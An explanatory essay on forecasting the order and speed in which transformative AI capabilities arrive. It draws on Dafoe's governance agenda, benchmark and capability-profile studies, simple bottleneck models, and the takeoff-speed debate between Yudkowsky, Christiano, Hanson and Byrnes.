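# Which capabilities of transformative AI arrive first, and whether they arrive gradually or all at once

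## The question and the terms it needs

AI governance is the study of how people, companies and governments can best manage the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on when particular capabilities arrive. AI systems may surpass people at writing software, persuading voters, running experiments or breaking into computer networks, and the consequences depend partly on which of these happens first and how soon the others follow.

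In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) asked what advanced AI systems will be able to do, when each capability will appear, and whether capabilities will come "gradually in sequence or rapidly across-the-board". These questions belong to the technical landscape, one of three parts into which Dafoe divided the field, alongside AI politics and ideal governance. Dafoe compared the field to building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, politics to the competing wishes of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to a master plan they might all accept. A planner who is wrong about the steel can design a city that won't stand, and a treaty or law on AI likewise depends on assumptions, stated or not, about what the systems will be able to do and when.

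Dafoe gave priority to the question of whether AI systems will at some point improve suddenly across a broad range of tasks. If they do, he wrote, much of the proposed work on sequences and kinds of AI would be "unproductive", because most transformative capabilities would arrive at the same moment. Knowing the order is useful because the gaps between capabilities give people time to prepare. If AI could find flaws in software three years before it could design a pathogen, for example, a government would have three years to learn from the first capability and get ready for the second. If the gap were only three weeks, knowing the order would help the government very little. Dafoe left the question open, listing several mechanisms that could produce rapid general progress alongside the sceptics' observation that technology tends to advance in a way that is "gradual, piecemeal, uneven, and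 spatially diffuse". If that holds for AI, some capabilities will arrive long before others, and their order is worth studying.

### Transformative AI

Dafoe defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He deliberately chose a definition between two other uses of "transformative". Some writers reserve the word for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, while others use it for any reorganisation of an industry. Dafoe thought the looser use dilutes attention and the stricter one makes it easy to overlook achievements that seem small when they happen, as the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would have seemed to most people. His definition doesn't require human-level intelligence, so a system that could only break into computers could qualify.

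In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) replaced the word "radical", which they thought too vague, with a scale of three levels. All three involve change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI could bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

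*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, instead defines AI as transformative when it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Under that definition, many capabilities, some of them dangerous, could arrive one after another before AI counted as transformative. Dafoe's definition, like the lowest level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, lets each capability count when it appears, so it is better suited to asking which capabilities come first.

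The word "could" in Dafoe's definition also matters. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone stressed *potential* because nobody can say in advance what a given type of system will do to society. In their example, the technology for surveilling a whole population already exists for those who can pay for it, but whether it permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on engineering.

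In late 2026, there was a wide gap between what AI could do and its effect on the economy. The economist Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had about thirty-five people. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he judged that ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. This is one person's judgement, and many former colleagues objected to an earlier version of it. Eight days after publishing that article, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also found small effects on national productivity so far, and reported that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Economic statistics are therefore a poor way to date the arrival of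 a capability, because they may not reflect it until years later.

### Capabilities and how to measure them

A capability is a kind of task that a system can complete at a stated level of quality and reliability. The level must be stated because the same model can have a capability by one standard and lack it by another. Researchers usually test for capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built at Google from 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four closely related variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the scoring rule required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Saying when AI became able to do such tasks therefore requires choosing a scoring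 rule.

The same benchmark shows that present systems exceed people at some tasks and trail them at others that seem similar or easier, an unevenness often called jaggedness. Kelly and colleagues noted that AI had reached gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, yet models from several companies failed to count the coffee mugs in a picture that had no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The results are good evidence that odd failures persist, but they are a poor guide to how common such failures are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly.

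The profile also changes over time. In 2018 Dafoe described systems that translated languages and recognised faces well but failed at Winograd schemas, short questions that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) expected OpenAI's models o1 and o3 to score near the top of WinoGrande, a benchmark of such questions.

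Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error (roughly, how badly it guesses the next word of a text) to the model's size, its data or its training compute. Whether an ability seems to arrive suddenly can depend on whether its progress is measured against compute or time. An ability that improves gradually as compute grows can still improve abruptly over time if a company multiplies its compute tenfold between one model and the next.

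### Two questions in one

Dafoe's phrase "gradually in sequence or rapidly across-the-board" combines two separate questions. The first is whether many capabilities reach a given level together or at clearly different times. The second is whether a single capability moves from rare to reliable success gradually or abruptly. The phrase covers two of the four possible combinations of answers, but there are examples of all four.

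AI capabilities can arrive separately and gradually. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, noted in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the figure was under ten minutes. Over the same period, leading systems continued to struggle to count objects in an image and to reason about physical space.

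Capabilities can arrive *together and abruptly*. Dafoe's example is deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. It brought advances in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing, which had seemed to be unrelated problems. These advances took several years, which is abrupt only compared with the decades of slower work before them.

Results from Ho and colleagues suggest that AI capabilities improve together and gradually. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. The best models rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The straight line is a real finding, because the method doesn't use dates. That capabilities improve together is partly an assumption, since the method gives each model only one number for its ability.

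Capabilities can arrive separately and abruptly. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, compares two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on six published tasks that the older model had not mastered. Success rose from 0% to 83% on a task that involved fitting a formula to data, and from 0% to 100% on a machine-learning research task. On another of the six, both models scored 0%.

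Showing that one capability arrived suddenly takes different evidence from showing that many arrived together. A sudden improvement on one task doesn't show that other tasks improved at the same time, and a common trend across many benchmarks doesn't show how fast any one capability improved.

### The success curve

Abruptness is hard to judge from success rates because they cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. As a system's ability grows, its success rate on any one task follows an S-shaped curve, flat near both limits and steeper in between. Statisticians straighten the curve by converting the success rate to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A system that succeeds half the time has odds of 1 to 1, and so log-odds of 0. The formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) converts log-odds *x* back into a success rate *p*.

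Suppose a system's log-odds on some task rise by 2 every year.

| Year | Log-odds | Success rate | Gain since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

Ability grows at the same pace throughout, and each year multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4. But the success rate rises little in the first year, goes from mostly failure to mostly success over the next two, and then levels off. Someone who tested the system only in years 1 and 3 would report a jump from 12% to 88%.

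Ho and colleagues used this curve to build their scale. In their formula, the log-odds equal α(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The more similar the benchmark's tasks are in difficulty, the steeper the curve. If the slope were four times as steep as in the table, the same yearly growth in capability would raise the score from 2% to 98% in one year.

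The formula also shows how one steadily growing ability can produce capabilities that arrive years apart. If a second task is harder than the first by 8 units of log-odds, the system in the table succeeds at it only 2% of the time when it succeeds at the first 98% of the time. It needs four more years to reach 98% on the second task. So capabilities that arrive at different times may still depend on the same underlying ability. AI systems can also improve while their scores on a test stay flat. Ho and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

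Real systems do not follow the curve exactly. METR, which fits the same kind of curve using the length of a task instead of its difficulty, found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks on which the curve predicts near-certain success. Some jumps in score also reflect a sudden gain in underlying ability, and a handful of attempts at one task may not be enough to distinguish these from jumps produced by steady gains. METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each task. A model with a true success rate of 12% would fail all eight about 36% of the time, and METR would then record 0%. Eight attempts are therefore too few to tell whether the rise from 0% to 83% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 started from about 12%, which would make it less than two of the steps in the table, or was a far bigger leap.

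## How analysts map the capabilities of advanced AI

A success curve describes a single task, so to say which capabilities arrive first, analysts also have to decide which capabilities to include and how finely to divide them. Some list the abilities that could shift power between countries, companies and citizens. Others grade AI systems on a scale of levels, score them on the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people, or follow each field of work as AI takes it over. These choices affect the answer, because progress between the same two models can look fairly even on one map and very uneven on another.

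### Lists of capabilities that could shift power

Dafoe listed areas in which superhuman AI could be transformative by itself, including cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, surveillance, lie detection, persuasion, finance, strategy, engineering and manufacturing. He noted that AI could also transform a society without doing anything new, by making existing capabilities much cheaper.

For each capability, Dafoe asked about its strategic properties, meaning roughly what its owners could do to others and how others could respond. A capability favours defence if, for a given goal, attacking takes more resources than defending. It is "destruction-biased" if it makes value easy to destroy, whether or not the attacker can seize any of it. It gives a first-mover advantage if actors gain by developing or using it before their rivals, in the extreme case enough to dominate the world. He also asked whether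 AI would concentrate power, whether it would help authoritarian or democratic governments, and whether it would be dual use, so that outsiders struggle to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

The ability to find flaws in software shows how hard these properties are to determine. It is dual use because defenders need it to repair flaws and attackers need it to exploit them. Which side gains more depends partly on things that have little to do with AI, such as how fast hospitals and power companies install repairs. Dafoe reported the AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that narrow defensive systems would beat general AI because they are specialised. Dafoe replied that, by the same logic, narrow attacking systems would also beat general AI.

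The order in which capabilities arrive also matters because of their strategic properties. AI that helps rival states monitor an arms agreement would be much more useful if it came before AI that could cripple an enemy's networks in a first strike.

A list like Dafoe's, however, doesn't specify how advanced a capability must be to count as having arrived. "Persuasion" could mean writing a better leaflet or changing the result of an election. The entries also overlap, since a good hacking system needs some ability in engineering and strategy.

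### Scales of levels

Analysts can use scales of levels to measure AI capabilities. The best known is *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI with something like the breadth of human intelligence, and the scale is comparable to the levels of automation for self-driving cars. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the scale's two dimensions: performance, which is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality, which is the range of tasks at which it reaches a target level of performance.

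A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, as an example of a narrow Virtuoso system. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", a level below Competent.

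A general system is assigned a level only when it meets the threshold on most tasks, so the scale is a poor guide to whether capabilities arrive suddenly. If a system reached expert level on a few more tasks every month for five years, its label would change on the day it crossed the halfway mark, even though nothing unusual happened that day. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that Morris and colleagues recognised only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are.

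The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation known for comparing countries' school systems, published a set of AI Capability Indicators in 2025 that keeps abilities apart. It has nine scales:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

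Each OECD scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI replicates every aspect of the human ability. The OECD places AI at a level only if it consistently and reliably shows most of the abilities described for that level.

The OECD's ratings all fell between level 2 and level 3, but this is weak evidence that AI has progressed evenly across capabilities. The scales have only five levels, and level 3 in vision may not be as hard to reach as level 3 in creativity. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and that expert judgement fills the gaps where no good tests exist. Each rating also describes the best AI of any type, so one may be based on a language model and another on a robot, and no single system necessarily reaches the rated level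 on every scale.

The ratings are also old. They describe AI in November 2024, so they leave out every model released in 2025 or 2026. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD promised an update for early 2026. In May 2026 the OECD used the indicators to estimate how far AI falls short of what each occupation requires. The gap was smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that require judgement in context, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions.

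### Cognitive profiles

Psychologists mapped human mental abilities long before anyone needed such a map for AI. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests draw on, puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Researchers built it over decades by looking for test scores that correlate across people.

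*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used this theory to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divided that standard into ten components worth 10% each, and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

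Equal weights are easy to understand, but they don't come from the psychological theory, which doesn't require hearing to count as much as reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates that theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they warned that the score does not directly predict automation. A model could transform an industry with a score well below 100%.

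Google DeepMind's more recent framework, which Dafoe co-wrote, divides the mind into ten faculties. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic ones: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues spread memory over three of their ten components, whereas Burnell and colleagues treated it as one faculty and added attention and metacognition. They propose giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, then reporting the share of people each system outperforms on each faculty. So far this is only a plan, and the profiles they published are of hypothetical systems. They also found large gaps in the available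 tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues profiled real systems in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They began with 18 capabilities and about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how heavily each question draws on each capability, from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions, grouping those that the same questions tend to require. They then estimated each system's capabilities from its right and wrong answers, using a model related to the success curve. In this model, the log-odds of a right answer depend on capability minus demand, and the dimension on which the system falls furthest short counts most.

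The six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, scored highest on semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), averaging 5.59 on a logarithmic scale. They scored lowest on object permanence (roughly, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight), at 0.29. They were also strong in language and social cognition, and weak at planning actions and reasoning about how to use objects. Scores varied much less between systems than between the eight dimensions. The systems differed most in planning, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the runner-up 2.37.

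Raw scores from the same tests vary much less across abilities. The systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that involve semantic memory and 46% of those that involve object permanence. Nearly every question requires some factual knowledge, so the 59% is close to the average for the whole set and reveals little about factual knowledge in particular. The statistical model can separate abilities that raw scores mix together, but it adds assumptions. Prunty and colleagues did not assume that a demand of 4 on one dimension equals a demand of 4 on another, so the height of the peaks and valleys is less certain than the ranking of systems within one dimension. Their estimates for object permanence were also the hardest to separate from those for other abilities. The six systems included small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the study is a better guide to the shape of AI's profile than to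 how capable the best systems are in late 2026.

### Two models on two maps

The choice of dimensions and weights can make a large difference to how GPT-4 and GPT-5 rate. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory as Hendrycks and colleagues but keeps only four cognitive abilities: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. The average of these four makes up half of its generality index. The other half is sensorimotor ability (sensing and moving a body), which Hendrycks and colleagues excluded.

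The table gives Hendrycks and colleagues' scores as a share of full marks on each component. The last column pairs the components with their nearest equivalents in LAPITHS. The pairing is approximate and only illustrative.

| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change in points | Nearest LAPITHS ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% | +10 | – |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% | +40 | Verbal |
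| Mathematics | 40% | 100% | +60 | Quantitative |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% | +70 | Fluid |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% | +20 | – |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% | 0 | – |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% | +40 | Visual |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% | +60 | – |
| Speed | 30% | 30% | 0 | – |

Progress on the ten-part map was uneven. Reasoning gained 70 points, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory gained nothing. The four cognitive abilities in LAPITHS each gained between 40 and 70 points, and their average rose from 25% to 77.5%. Someone who looked only at those four would see fast, broad progress, because they leave out the components that did not improve. If both models score zero on the other half of the index because neither has a body, the total rises only from 12.5% to about 39%, and half of the index shows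 no progress.

The overall score also depends on how the separate scores are combined. A plain average lets strength in mathematics make up for a failure of memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argued that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can hold back the rest, and recalculated the scores with a family of averages that increasingly penalise imbalance. GPT-5 scored 58% on the plain average (a point above the published figure), 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Fourati's summary measure, an average over the whole family, put GPT-5 at 24% and GPT-4 at 7%.

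The objection is reasonable, but the exact numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the result zero. GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaced its zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. Using 0.1% of full marks instead would give about 31%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead gives GPT-5 a single overall score, 150 on its capabilities index, which doesn't show how even or uneven its capabilities are.

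### Transitions field by field

Analysts can also map AI's progress by whether people, AI or the two together do best in each field, rather than by mental abilities. This approach divides a field's history into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, although AI may begin to help. In the "cyborg period", people and AI have different strengths, and a team of both beats either one alone. In the AI period, AI is so far ahead that a human partner adds nothing or gets in the way. Chess and go have been through all three stages, while global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades.

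A field can therefore have two transitions, years apart or close together. Some fields may never enter an AI period, and others may skip the cyborg period. The order matters most for fields where progress would affect all the others, such as AI research, persuasion and coordination among large groups. If AI transforms coordination first, governments might use it to help negotiate limits on AI before the systems become much more powerful. If it transforms AI research and the spread of ideas first, new ideologies about AI could take hold while the systems are improving quickly, and governments might respond by nationalising the leading laboratories.

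Proponents of this map expect cyborg periods to be pivotal even if they are short, because people working with AI would have more power than anyone has had before and would still make the decisions. Those people could use that power to make AI safer or to gain an advantage over everyone else.

In principle, the stages are easy to test by comparing how people, AI and mixed teams do the same work, but one field can be in two stages at once. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) described asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects cities are planning. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before the launch because he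 doubted that the model could handle sales and marketing alone, and he guessed that a few hours of human work a week would fill the gap. This was a single informal trial, but if his guess is right, planning a small business may be close to its AI period while running one is still in a cyborg period.

### Does "AGI" name a real bundle?

If the capabilities grouped under "AGI" really belong together, they should arrive at more or less the same time, and a map that marked only AGI would be more useful than any of the detailed ones. But analysts don't agree on what to mark. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists a dozen names for advanced AI, and "AGI" alone has very different definitions. Among those collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, one requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, and another requires AI to beat the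 smartest people at every cognitive skill.

Dafoe used the term for AI that can reason broadly across domains, even if at first it reasons no better than a small child. He argued that the concept matters strategically to the extent that such AI gains its capabilities as a bundle, has transformative consequences such as setting off rapid progress elsewhere, and arrives early in the sequence. He thought the second condition plausible but had doubts about the other two.

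He doubted the bundle because general reasoning might come in several kinds, with AI far ahead of people at some and behind at others. Human abilities do come bundled, in that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the rest, as Fourati notes. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, which is good evidence that AI need not acquire the human bundle all at once. Yet the six systems that Prunty and colleagues tested had nearly the same profile as one another, so AI may have its own bundle, in which knowledge and language come early and reasoning about objects comes late. Similar training methods could also explain the resemblance. Benchmark statistics on many more models offer a more direct test of whether AI's abilities form a single dimension.

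Dafoe also doubted that AGI would come early, since AI that excels at surveillance, hacking or designing circuits might be much easier to build. Whether AGI could come early depends heavily on how it is defined. If it means human-level ability at everything, it arrives only when the last of those abilities does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that this kind of definition is coherent even when AI's abilities are uneven. But it concedes that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains. AGI defined this way would give no warning of the capabilities that come before it. Developers' danger thresholds avoid this problem because they name particular capabilities.

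A looser definition puts AGI much earlier. Mollick counted a system as AGI if it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. By that standard he judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and he found that its failures had moved from simple errors to matters of taste and judgement. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless and the second was childish, and the model detected neither problem. His definition leaves out physical work and most of what goes into an actual job, so many capabilities could still arrive after AI meets it.

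In the mechanism Dafoe described, the consequences would come from a general learner that could pick up new fields quickly, with a machine's speed and memory and a library of specialised systems to call on. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage suggests that an important part of this was still missing in 2025. A model that could store long-term memories might have larger effects than its total score would suggest, because perfect memory storage would add only 10 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the same as perfect hearing would add for a model that started with none.

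## Arguments from theory and from the history of technology

If GPT-5 lacked only a working long-term memory, one improvement might make it better at many tasks at once. Dafoe listed several other ways in which progress could become both rapid and general. Most of them make progress either rapid or general, but not both, unless some further condition holds.

### Seven mechanisms

The table takes the two questions separately for each mechanism. The mechanisms are Dafoe's, but he did not classify them in this way.

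| Mechanism | Do capabilities arrive together? | Do they arrive abruptly? |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks depend on one common capability | Yes | Only if the common capability does |
| Capabilities in a cluster make one another easier | Within the cluster | Fairly, since each advance speeds up the next |
| Someone removes a bottleneck | Only if the tasks share it | Yes, if it goes quickly |
| A discovery releases a large stock of some unused input (an overhang) | Only if many tasks can use the stock | Yes |
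| AI speeds up AI research | Probably, though skill at research has to come first | In calendar time, if the feedback is strong enough |
| Investment surges | Across whatever investors fund | In calendar time, but not relative to compute |
| Systems cost a lot to train and little to copy | Not for this reason alone | In their use, but not in their ability |

Dafoe gives deep learning as an example of a common capability. He thought that better transfer learning, using what a system learned on one task to do another, might have a similar effect. Such an ability could develop gradually. If it took ten years, the tasks that depend on it would improve together over that time.

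In his example of a cluster, a system that understands text can easily turn the internet into training data for other tasks. That data could help AI systems learn how different fields relate, which would improve transfer learning and, in turn, their understanding of language.

A bottleneck can limit progress on one task or on many. Dafoe noted that AI had sometimes improved suddenly at one task after somebody released a large dataset for it. A dataset for a skill that many tasks require would bring much broader progress.

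An overhang can build up for years without anyone noticing. If companies already own enough chips to run a far better algorithm, discovering one could improve their systems as fast as engineers can install it. Dafoe also mentioned badly secured computers that an AI system could take over, algorithmic ideas that nobody has had yet, and digitised text such as science textbooks. Large language models were later trained on such text, and they improved at many tasks at the same time.

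For AI research to keep accelerating itself, each improvement has to lead to a larger one. If an improvement of 1 unit lets an AI system find another half as large, and so on, the gains add up to only 2 units. If each improvement is instead 20% larger than the last, the tenth is about five times the size of the first. The term "intelligence explosion" usually refers to this second case.

The ease of copying AI systems affects how much work AI does more than what it can do. Dafoe pointed out that the computers used to train a system could then run thousands of copies of it. A company might therefore go from having no AI chemist to having thousands in a few days, even if the research took a decade.

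### Shared and separate bottlenecks

Dafoe illustrated bottlenecks and overhangs with a short formula:

progress = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*)

Suppose progress equals the lowest of three inputs (algorithms, data and compute), each on a scale from 0 to 1. If algorithms are at 0 while data and compute are at 1, progress is 0, and better algorithms alone can raise it to 1. If algorithms and data are both at 0 and compute is at 1, the compute is an overhang, meaning it has no effect until both algorithms and data improve, and then it is ready to use.

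The same formula can describe several capabilities. Suppose hacking, biology and robot control all need a shared input, such as general reasoning, and each also needs an input of its own, such as specialised training data. The level of each capability is the lower of its two inputs.

| Capability | Its own input | Level when the shared input is 0.1 | Level when the shared input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
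| Hacking | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Biology | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot control | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When the shared input improves, hacking and biology advance together. Robot control hardly changes, because a different input now limits it. After that, each capability is limited by its own input, so they advance one at a time. The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 seem to fit this mixed pattern, with large gains in reasoning and mathematics and none in memory storage, although scores alone aren't enough to identify which inputs were missing.

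The formula allows progress to be gradual. If the shared input rises by 0.1 a year, hacking and biology also rise by 0.1 a year. The formula assumes that no input can replace another, but developers can often make up for a weaker algorithm with more compute, so real progress should be smoother than the formula predicts.

### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew his main evidence for a sudden general advance from human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA but can't build anything close to a nuclear power station. Humans can, although evolution never selected them for nuclear engineering. He inferred that a fairly small change in the brain must have improved ability in many fields at once. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his comparison with "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the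 last gear is added". He thought AI could cross such a threshold even without improving itself.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so their uselessness is little evidence of how hard it is to make something moderately useful. A trait can change very quickly when nothing has been selecting for it. AI companies do select for usefulness, and they would build and sell the intermediate versions, so he expected very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI.

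Yudkowsky replied that evolution still found a design that generalises very widely after adding few genes, and that AI developers might find one too. He also doubted that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas would have close to 95% of the effect. A locomotive missing a vital part, for example, doesn't run at all.

The disagreement depends on whether partly general AI is partly useful, and experience with language models supports Christiano's view that it is. GPT-5 could not store long-term memories and its vision was much weaker than its reasoning, but people found many uses for it. This doesn't rule out an undiscovered design that is more general.

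### The argument from self-improvement

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what return an AI system would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question a simple form in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply constant effort and recalcitrance doesn't change, intelligence grows linearly. If the system does its own research, effort grows with its intelligence, and the growth becomes exponential. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth is linear again.

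The formula therefore can't show whether takeoff would be gradual or sudden without an estimate of how quickly the remaining problems get harder. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff to superintelligence as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days.

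The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, in essays later collected in a book. Hanson expected AI to improve through many small innovations, made by many groups that trade with and learn from one another. To pull far ahead, a single project would have to out-invent everyone else combined. This is a good objection to the idea of one small team suddenly overtaking the world, but a weaker objection to many capabilities arriving together, since they could do so at every leading company at about the same time. Dafoe noted that the sceptics were mainly arguing against progress concentrated in one place.

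### The argument from a new kind of algorithm

The researcher Steven Byrnes expects a sudden advance for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but a different kind of algorithm eventually will. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system's sudden leap to superintelligence.) His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system that can pick up vision, language or engineering. The cortex's design has to fit into a small genome, so it can't be extremely complicated.

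If he is right, most capabilities should arrive almost together. This kind of AI would learn a new subject, such as industrial design, the way a person does, without anyone having to adapt it first.

Byrnes also expects the change to be abrupt. Language models learn by imitating human text, which gives quick results but, in his view, limits how far they can go. An algorithm that learned from scratch would look unimpressive for much longer. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games. Getting such a program to a skilled person's level takes a lot of work, but getting it well beyond that takes very little more.

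Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with only 0 to 30 person-years of research, in two years at most. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train it to human level. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that progress would be very fast even without self-improvement. The numbers are guesses, based largely on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes.

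One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes conceded that such late breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but he gave wheeled suitcases as an example. He also argued that a very hard problem can have a short, elegant answer, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had not settled despite a million-dollar prize.

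Byrnes's main premise, that language models can't reach superintelligence, is still untested, and he said he wouldn't argue for it in the essay.

Another objection, suggested by Christiano's view, is that AI would have speed, scale and cheap copying before it matched people in other ways. Companies could use these strengths to make up for its weaknesses, so progress would be gradual. Byrnes replied that gradual progress would require an obstacle that was slow to fix and that kept the AI impressive but short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He couldn't think of such an obstacle.

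One reader of *Foom and Doom 1* expected less complete versions of the new algorithm to come before the complete one. Another noted that several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, match it without clearly beating it. That would mean most gains come from scale. A third replied that these designs may share a limit because they take the same basic approach. If so, their similar results are weak evidence of how well a different kind of algorithm would work.

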